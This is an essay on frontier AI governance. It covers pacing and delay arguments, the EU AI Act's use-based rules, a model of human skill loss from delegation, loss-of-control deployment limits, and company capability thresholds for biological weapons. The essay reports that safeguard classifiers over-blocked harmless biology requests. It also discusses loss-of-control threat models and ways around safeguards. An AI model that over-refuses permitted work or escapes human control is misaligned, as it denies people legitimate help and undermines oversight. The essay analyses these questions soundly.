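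Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but his essay does not propose halting training. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Next, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November, he followed the essay with proposals for legislation.

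The argument about 2023 is weaker for institutions than for technical research. Amodei says that slowing down now would also give the public time to deliberate. That reason did not depend on how capable the models were. Legislators could have used an earlier pause to set up inspections or decide who could stop a training run. Amodei's comparison with bacteria shows why alignment researchers might have wasted the time.

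Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could help a leading company stay ahead. The claim that researchers can now learn more from a delay may still be true, but the company's interest in a delay is a good reason to have somebody outside it check how the time is used.

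### What a delay costs

Amodei's essay also contains a strong argument against delay. It predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the prediction is right, each year of delay also harms people, even if nobody can identify them.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, examines this trade-off in more detail. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The essay concerns superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and starts from the assumption that people could lose control of it, with catastrophic results. The argument depends on this large loss, which readers who reject the assumption have no reason to accept.

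Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, then during each year of delay some of them die before they can benefit. Bostrom concluded that even a perfectly run slowdown should generally last a few years at most. A high initial risk does not by itself justify a longer slowdown. If the risk of catastrophe is 99% and further research would not reduce it, then on Bostrom's premises waiting does not help people who will die in the meantime anyway.

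Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, or 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. Carlsmith also gives considerable weight to future generations, which strengthens the case for delay.

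The conclusion depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, and the figure for that is Carlsmith's judgement. The rate could also change during the delay. If AI made biological weapons easier to produce while defences lagged, the background risk would rise and waiting would become more dangerous. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for a formal proof of safety, or who think a pause is worthwhile even when the risk from AI is 1% or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling.

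Delaying an open-weight release usually sacrifices much less than delaying all AI development, because the developer can offer hosted access in the meantime. Suppose publication would provide 10 units of benefit in the first period and hosted access provides 6. Waiting then gives up only 4, and testing needs to catch just over a quarter of dangerous models to justify the delay, instead of the two thirds needed without hosted access. The remaining loss falls on people who need to run the model on their own premises.

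### Rivals who do not wait

A developer who waits may avoid no loss if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model. In the worked example, let *r* be the probability that a rival does so, and assume that a second dangerous release adds no further harm. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 15 × (1 − *r*), which exceeds the loss of 10 from waiting only if *r* is below one third. A company acting alone among many rivals therefore has a weaker case for waiting than a government that can restrain them all.

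A rival may also gain a lead that nobody can later reverse. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that democratic countries slow down, authoritarian ones catch up, and one of them uses AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

But rushing is not always a country's best choice in a race. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Your country has reason to rush if the other does. If the other holds back, rushing would raise the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that risk. Each country does best to copy the other, so an agreement could hold once each trusted the other to keep it. It would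 fail if one government thought the danger was imaginary, because that government would rush whatever the other did.

Political reactions in September 2026 gave some support to both views. Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

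Even a successful agreement might hold rivals back for only a limited time, because better training methods would keep reducing the computing power they need. Carlsmith cites a rate close to Barnett's low estimate, with the requirement halving about every 8 months. At that rate, a group with 10% of a pausing leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. These methods might improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that restraint for a few years is plausible and restraint for decades much less so. Extra safety research would also help most in the early years.

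### Rules that are hard to undo

Regulation can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible, for example when they include equipment that has only one use. A government that required special monitoring hardware in every AI chip could not recover the money if the danger proved imaginary. Interest groups can also form around a rule, as Collingridge's readers expect them to form around a technology. They might include inspectors whose jobs depend on the rule or large companies that can afford to comply when small competitors cannot.

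The blogger thedavidsj raises a more serious version of this objection in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Some proposals to slow AI would place the world's computing power under strict control. Whoever ran such a system would have great power and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society, ending the choices that the policy was meant to preserve for humanity.

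Carlsmith shares the concern and ranks concentration of power as the most prominent way restraint could do more harm than good. The danger depends on the kind of rule. American aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and a national AI regulator could similarly approve models without controlling them. An international body would find this harder, because its staff would have to see developers' secrets to judge whether the next model was safe, and each country would fear that the staff were passing them to its rivals. Governments might respond by merging their projects or letting one dominant country enforce the rules, either of which would concentrate power.

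Carlsmith proposes building the capacity to slow AI development now and deciding later how much to use it. The precautions could include independent oversight bodies, public reporting and sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause suits a temporary reporting duty because companies can stop filing reports when the law expires. It offers less protection against an authority that controls most of the world's computing, because that authority might be powerful enough to secure its own renewal.

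## Regulating what AI is used for

A use rule leaves developers free to build general-purpose models and attaches duties to particular purposes, so enforcing it does not require control of the world's computing. The simplest kind punishes people who do something harmful with AI. Another kind requires precautions before anyone uses an AI system in a sensitive setting such as a hospital or a police force. The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, relies heavily on the second kind. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

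### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans ten practices outright. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, lists them all. Eight date from the original Act, including bans on predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a personality profile, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. The EU added two more in 2026, which cover child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented.

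"High-risk" uses, the tier below the banned ones, are legal if the people responsible meet certain duties. A system can fall into this tier if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. It can also do so if it serves a purpose listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

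In most of these cases, the system's "intended purpose" triggers the rules. The Act defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the intended purpose as one of two things to settle before classifying a system. Two products built on the same model can therefore fall into different classes, depending largely on how their providers describe them.

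The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it has no rules on autonomous weapons. It also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, though lawyers dispute how far this exemption extends. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with duties that depend on the model rather than its use.

### A hiring tool under the Act

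Suppose a small software firm builds a hiring tool on top of another company's model. The tool reads CVs, compares them with a job description and shows recruiters the five best matches. None of the bans applies to this tool, but the firm would have to refuse if a customer asked for a feature that read employees' moods through their webcams.

The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission classes nearly the same product as high-risk in a worked example. Recruiters in that example can override the ranking, but the scores are still a primary input to their decisions. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* confirms that, under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

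The firm might seek an exemption under the European Commission's *Article 6*, which covers a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a later assessment. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling includes predicting people's performance at work, so a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them.

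Other products that the firm could build on the same model would fare differently in the Commission's examples:

| Product | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for recruiters | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers in an online assessment | High-risk |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
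| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside the list, because the applicant controls it |

For the ranking tool, the firm must set up a continuous process for managing risk, use relevant and representative data, write technical documentation, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The tool must also keep automatic logs, which the firm has to retain for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. Under the rules reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the firm must then put the tool through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark, and comply with the registration rules.

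For a hiring tool, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessor, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A careless firm could therefore certify a biased tool, and the bias might go unnoticed until a regulator asked for the paperwork or a rejected applicant complained.

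### What applies in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the hiring firm does not yet have to do any of this. The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) listed CV analysis among the affected uses. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline.

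| Part of the Act | Start date | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | February 2, 2025 | Applies |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | February 2, 2025; weaker wording since July 2026 | Applies |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems sold earlier | Applies |
| The two new bans | December 2, 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | December 2, 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
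| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The postponement covers the classification rule as well as the duties that depend on it. The European Union says that the technical standards telling providers how to comply, and the national authorities that would supervise them, were not ready on time. A firm that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty, so without the standards it would have to guess. This is a fair reason for delay, but it also shows that a rule passed early can still take effect late.

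The Act also exempts systems already on the market. If the firm lawfully sells one copy of its tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore build its recruitment around an exempt tool in 2027 and still be using it years later. The exemption will probably not last long for a product that developers update constantly, although there will be arguments about which updates are significant. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

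### The case for regulating uses

Whether an AI system does harm depends heavily on what people use it for. A model that misreads one page in fifty is a nuisance when it summarises restaurant reviews but a serious problem when it screens asylum claims, even though a test of the model gives the same error rate in both cases. By regulating how asylum offices use AI, legislators can require better accuracy there without imposing the same requirement on restaurant reviews.

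The same ability can also be used for good or harm. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, is useful to both authorised testers and intruders. A rule on uses can forbid unauthorised break-ins while letting people who repair networks keep the tool, and a court can determine who had permission.

Existing law already covers many of these harms. An employer who rejects women because a ranking tool scores them lower can be liable for discrimination even without an AI-specific law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concludes that current legal frameworks are reasonably suited to self-driving cars, robots and drones. Courts and specialist regulators know these fields and can respond to actual injuries instead of predicted ones.

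Rules on use also spare many small developers. Ball objects to model-based thresholds because the frontier moves so fast that a threshold set for today's largest models will later cover small firms that may be unable to comply. He also notes that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, which makes "the model" an awkward thing to regulate. A use such as filtering job applications stays much the same however often the software changes.

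The last advantage applies only to some small firms. A start-up that trains a modest model for no listed purpose escapes the high-risk duties. The hiring firm is just as small but has to do the paperwork, while the far richer company that trained the underlying model may have little of it to do. The original Act reduced this burden by giving small firms a simplified documentation form. The July amendment extended the form to somewhat larger companies. It also let all small and medium-sized firms meet the quality-management duty in a simpler way that had been reserved for the very smallest.

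Ball, who does not oppose use rules, points out that many of them are less light than their reputation suggests because they are preventive duties, not penalties for misuse. They apply to every honest provider before anyone has done anything wrong, and Ball warns that they "can easily become onerous". The Act's rules on hiring tools are of this kind. A law that only punished discriminatory hiring would cost careful employers much less, but it would come too late for the applicants. If a tool wrongly marks down 10,000 people before anyone notices, a court can award damages but can't rerun the hiring for jobs that other people now hold. People who want to "regulate uses, not technology" should therefore say which kind of law they mean, because only the preventive kind applies before irreversible harm occurs.

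### Where use rules arrive too late

Criminals ignore requirements such as conformity assessments. A ban lets prosecutors charge offenders they can find, but it does not make an attack harder to carry out. Even the new ban on sexual images has a gap of this kind. Its limits on use apply to deployers, and Osborne Clarke's text excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity from that definition. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home could be held liable only under other laws, if any apply.

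Ball concludes that even well-designed use rules are insufficient for frontier models. One reason is that software can be copied without limit, so one offender can act on a very large scale. Another is that only the developer can take primary responsibility for the useful safeguards, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its limits or monitoring requests for signs of abuse. A use rule aimed at users does not require the developer to adopt these safeguards.

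A second difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. The company that trained the hiring firm's model may have advertised it for "writing and analysis", which is on none of the Act's lists. If a customer turns such a system into a high-risk one, the Act will treat the customer as the new provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough to avoid that duty. This division of responsibility makes sense for a hiring tool, because the firm that chose the purpose knows most about it, but it works badly when the danger comes from the model itself and would be present in any product built on it.

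The timing of use-based rules is worst for models with published weights. The Act exempts systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or need to be transparent about AI-generated content. If a developer publishes a capable model without naming a purpose, the high-risk duties begin only when someone else builds a listed product on it. By then a regulator can stop a dangerous use but cannot recall the model. In April 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed the added risk, but he accepted that this could change.

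The two new bans partly close this gap. They forbid selling or releasing a system intended to make the prohibited images. They also forbid releasing one whose design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has built in reasonable safeguards. This second part applies before anyone has misused the system and depends on what the system can do. It is in effect a capability rule for a single harm, although the regulation's preamble states that developers may still work on the underlying image-making ability.

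These bans also cover open-source systems. But the duty covers only what users can achieve without "significant technical modification", and the preamble calls for later corrections only where they are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. A developer could therefore comply on the day it released a well-guarded image model, even if someone worked out how to strip the safeguards a week later.

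### Irreversible changes that a model test would miss

Use rules work better against irreversible changes that come from how people use a system. A model far below any plausible capability threshold can do lasting damage if an operator lets it run a power grid unsupervised. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, regardless of how capable the system that caused it is.

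A use rule can also require people to keep a step reversible. The Act generally requires police to get authorisation from a court or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition to identify people in public. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Deletion prevents the refused use from leaving a permanent record of everyone who walked past, though it cannot undo an arrest made in the meantime.

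Human skill is harder to restore, because people cannot get back the months in which they did not practise. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced doctors whose rate of finding precancerous growths in the bowel without AI was 21% lower after 12 weeks of working with it. It also cites a study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on an unassisted exam. The decline disappeared in a second group, which used a tutoring version of GPT-4 that gave hints but no direct answers. Both groups used the same underlying model, so a test of the model could not have predicted the difference.

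### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues ask whether such losses could feed on themselves until people could no longer do the work at all. Their answer is a mathematical model, not an observation of anything that has happened. It follows two quantities between 0 and 1. *H* is human capability, and *D* is delegation, the share of the work that people hand to AI. The first equation describes how skill changes over time:

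d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term is learning, at rate α. It shrinks when people delegate more, because they practise less, and when they have little skill left to build on. The constant ε, set at 0.01, represents the ability to learn again from almost nothing. The second term is forgetting, at rate β. It grows as people delegate more. The equation rests on three assumptions, each plausible on its own: learning needs some existing skill, learning needs practice, and people forget what they do not use.

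The second equation describes how delegation changes:

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *K* is the AI's capability, and *D̄* is the average delegation among everyone else. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (at a rate set by γ) and when others delegate (at a rate set by δ). This creates a loop in which delegation weakens skill, widening the gap between *K* and *H* and leading to more delegation.

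As long as *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep their full skill and delegate nothing or lose it and delegate everything, depending on where they start. Park and colleagues then simulated many individual people with some randomness, for 50 levels of AI capability and with 50 runs at each. Average skill settled at these values:

| AI capability (*K*) | Human capability (*H*) |
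|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. Skill falls most steeply at about *K* = 0.85, which the paper calls the critical level. The standard simulation assumes that AI can do 70% of the tasks in a job, that social pressure is moderate (δ = 0.5), and that the AI is unavailable 5% of the time. When Park and colleagues varied their assumptions, the critical level moved between 0.82 and 0.92. The 0.85 figure comes only from the simulation; in the equations, the skilled outcome does not disappear until *K* reaches 1.

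The evidence for the model is uneven. Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate for each of four fields (education, medicine, navigation and aviation) to match a single measured decline, and they acknowledge that such a fit cannot test the model. A broader comparison uses 102 national results from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores. But it uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and most of the results date from before chatbots existed. Schools also changed in many other ways between 2003 and 2022, and went through a pandemic. A good fit to a gentle decline also provides little evidence about a sudden collapse, which nobody has yet seen in the data.

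The paper's claim that the loss is nearly irreversible is weaker than it sounds. Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from complete dependence takes around 1/(αε), which is 100/α. But if everybody stopped delegating at once, skill would rise under the first equation from 0 to 0.5 in about 4.6/α, and from 0.5 to 0.9 in about another 2.2/α, because learning speeds up as skill returns. So in the equations, skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating. That may well be realistic for a hospital that has dismissed its senior staff and sold the old equipment, but it is a claim about institutions more than about memory.

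The paper's own figures suggest that a capability threshold would be the wrong instrument, although the paper presents its critical level as a foundation for one. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 of expert level by March 2023, based on average scores on four tests, including medical and law exams, so a rule that waited for 0.85 would have come too late. Exam scores also don't measure how much work people have handed over. Park and colleagues instead simulate a use rule. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, they kept 92% more capability than in the standard simulation. The exact figure deserves little confidence, but regular practice requires few resources and is easy to abandon if it proves unnecessary. It would also protect the human oversight that the AI Act requires, because a reviewer who can no longer do the task would struggle to catch the machine's mistakes.

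### Limiting high-stakes deployments

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies similar reasoning to systems that people might fail to restrain. It sorts such failures by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and may require great sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Some bounded cases would still be irreversible in practice, since containing them could require more sacrifices than anyone could bear.

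Stix and colleagues think that researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Their playbook works around this uncertainty by concentrating on how people deploy a system, which decision-makers can act on immediately. It recommends policies that describe acceptable deployments, and it directs attention to three things that the people deploying a system can already decide:

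- The deployment context is the system's task and surroundings. Decision-makers should review whether the context is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research may be, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
- Affordances are the means of affecting the world that a system has available, such as an internet connection.
- Permissions are what the system may do with those means, which should be the minimum that the task requires.

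A water company could apply this kind of limit now by letting a model read sensor data and suggest repairs, but not connecting it to the valves. The company could still connect the model next year if the evidence improves, and it doesn't need to estimate how capable the model is. It would give up whatever efficiency the connection would have brought. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure for riskier deployments to grow, so such limits will probably become harder to maintain. They also argue that the danger would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because an aligned system can still malfunction.

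The Act only partly covers these contexts. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but the Act permits such systems if the provider meets the duties. The Act excludes military uses entirely, and AI research is not among the eight listed areas, even though helping to build its own successor may be the most consequential use of an AI system. The playbook's method also relies on whoever runs the system to show restraint, which nobody can count on once a model's weights are public.

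## Regulating what AI models can do

A capability threshold, unlike a limit on deployment, binds a model's developer and can apply while the developer still holds the only copies. Whoever sets the threshold must decide in advance which ability counts as dangerous and what must happen once a model has it.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 shows how this works for biological and chemical weapons. Mythos 5.1 is the successor to Mythos 5, which the US government suspended in June 2026. The worst harm the card considers is a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19's or worse. Anthropic thinks a shortage of expertise is the main barrier to such a weapon today, because few specialists, perhaps hundreds, could lead the work.

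The company's higher threshold, CB-2, follows from that diagnosis. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of those specialists, from designing a weapon to releasing it. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon and use it.

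Both thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. For CB-2, the policy compares a team that has the new model with one that has only the best AI of 2023. If testers instead compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look too small to count.

Anthropic cannot ask people to build a weapon, so its tests use substitutes. It ran many of them on a version of the model without safeguards, since refusals would hide what the model can do. In one exercise, specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide). In another, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary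 engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, three had general microbiologists, and all five worked with people skilled in using AI. Anthropic also ran automated tests, including an RNA design task that 57 human participants had attempted.

The results were mixed. The biologists gave the model a median score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. One of the three chemists gave it 0, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. But in the crop disease exercise, the graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Users also found that some of the model's figures were off by a factor of ten or more and that some were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often.

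Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. The company treated CB-1 as crossed, while admitting that it could not be sure. It therefore applied the safeguards that go with CB-1:

- classifiers that screen requests in real time
- vetting for users who need an exemption from the classifiers
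- rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards
- security against theft of the weights

It also restricted some biological research that could serve either good or harmful ends, although its policy did not yet require this.

The step from the results to the judgement is the least certain in this chain. The crop disease exercise suggests that the model can already replace some expertise, but the specialists' scores suggest that it cannot replace the rarest kind. No formula combines the two results, so the decision depends on how Anthropic's staff weigh them.

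Safeguards also hinder honest users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% in August, because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Because Anthropic hosts its models, it can also act against individual users. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company said in September that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

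### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

CB-1 and CB-2 describe what a model can do, but not how much danger is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on older industries to distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

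In principle, a risk threshold is better than a capability threshold, because the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access and what safeguards are in place. It also forces a company to decide how much risk is too much before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. However, the risk is difficult to estimate.

Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. Suppose also that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, and that each would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. A model that multiplies each group's chance by *k* adds a yearly risk of about 20 × (*k* − 1) / 100,000. This reaches the government's limit when *k* is 6, so the capability threshold is the ability to make a group six times as likely to succeed. If there are 200 such groups, *k* only has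 to reach 1.5. With 20 groups, safeguards that keep nine in ten of them from using the model raise the permitted *k* to 51.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. A company could therefore pass almost any model by choosing convenient inputs, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to make artificially low estimates. They recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those when deciding about a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures a plant needs. Koessler and colleagues also think governments have a better claim than companies to decide what risk is acceptable, because the rest of society bears that risk.

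Practice since 2024 has mostly followed the part of this advice that concerns capabilities. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice agree to define levels of systemic risk in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates. Anthropic's current policy combines capability and risk thresholds. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the policy calls for a strong argument that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a risk threshold, but it has no number, so it is hard to show that a company has exceeded it.

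### What the companies have promised

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic made a firm commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that no longer makes the promise unconditionally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a "binary trigger". One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

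The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two compare as follows for biological and chemical weapons.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, help with known weapons | Keep or strengthen its existing protections | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
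| CB-2, expertise for new weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and give policymakers advice on the likeliest threats | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, which probably requires much stronger security against theft |

Anthropic's firm plans for CB-2 therefore fall short of what it believes the danger requires. The company still promises to delay, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

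A pause by one company may achieve little, as in the earlier arithmetic about rivals, and Anthropic adds that the least careful developers would then set the pace. But Anthropic concedes in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in anticipation of a race it might lose. Its remaining promise also lapses when a rival catches up, which is when competition would make caution hardest.

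The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge significant risks even when it contributes only a small part of them. If it justifies a decision largely by what other developers are doing, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. An honest account of the danger may be more useful than a pause that a company would abandon under pressure, if someone with power over the company acts on it.

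OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each tracked danger. "High" models could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys them. "Critical" models could open new routes to severe harm, and require safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests under this framework, which included attempts by specialists to misuse the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a written case for the model's safety before external release and, for the most advanced abilities in AI research, before large-scale internal use.

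The three companies disagree more about when a duty begins than about which abilities are dangerous. OpenAI attaches some duties to development, while Anthropic relies more on regular reports about all its models. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a kind of condition that Anthropic adopted later. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", its top level, and still gave it to approved customers, so reaching that level does not amount to a ban.

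Each company can rewrite its own safety framework. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, limits this freedom a little by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Anthropic has become less certain that its models fall below CB-2, its higher biological threshold, as they have improved. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

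The company had reworded the threshold two weeks before that release. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company policies, the old text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". The new wording is more precise and easier to test, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems closer to meeting the old wording than the new. An outside regulator would have had to give notice before making such a change, and could have heard objections.

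In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had previously ruled out CB-2. It received the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. In November, the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, while everyone else uses Fable 5.2, the version with stronger safeguards.

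In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the November decision but doubts the method behind it. The system card describes an exercise in which teams using the model wrote research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model, the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours available. But no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

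Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these system cards, complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Each model is a little better than the last, and the company then makes a judgement. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining failures, causing a sudden change, and is not convinced that these tests would reveal it in advance.

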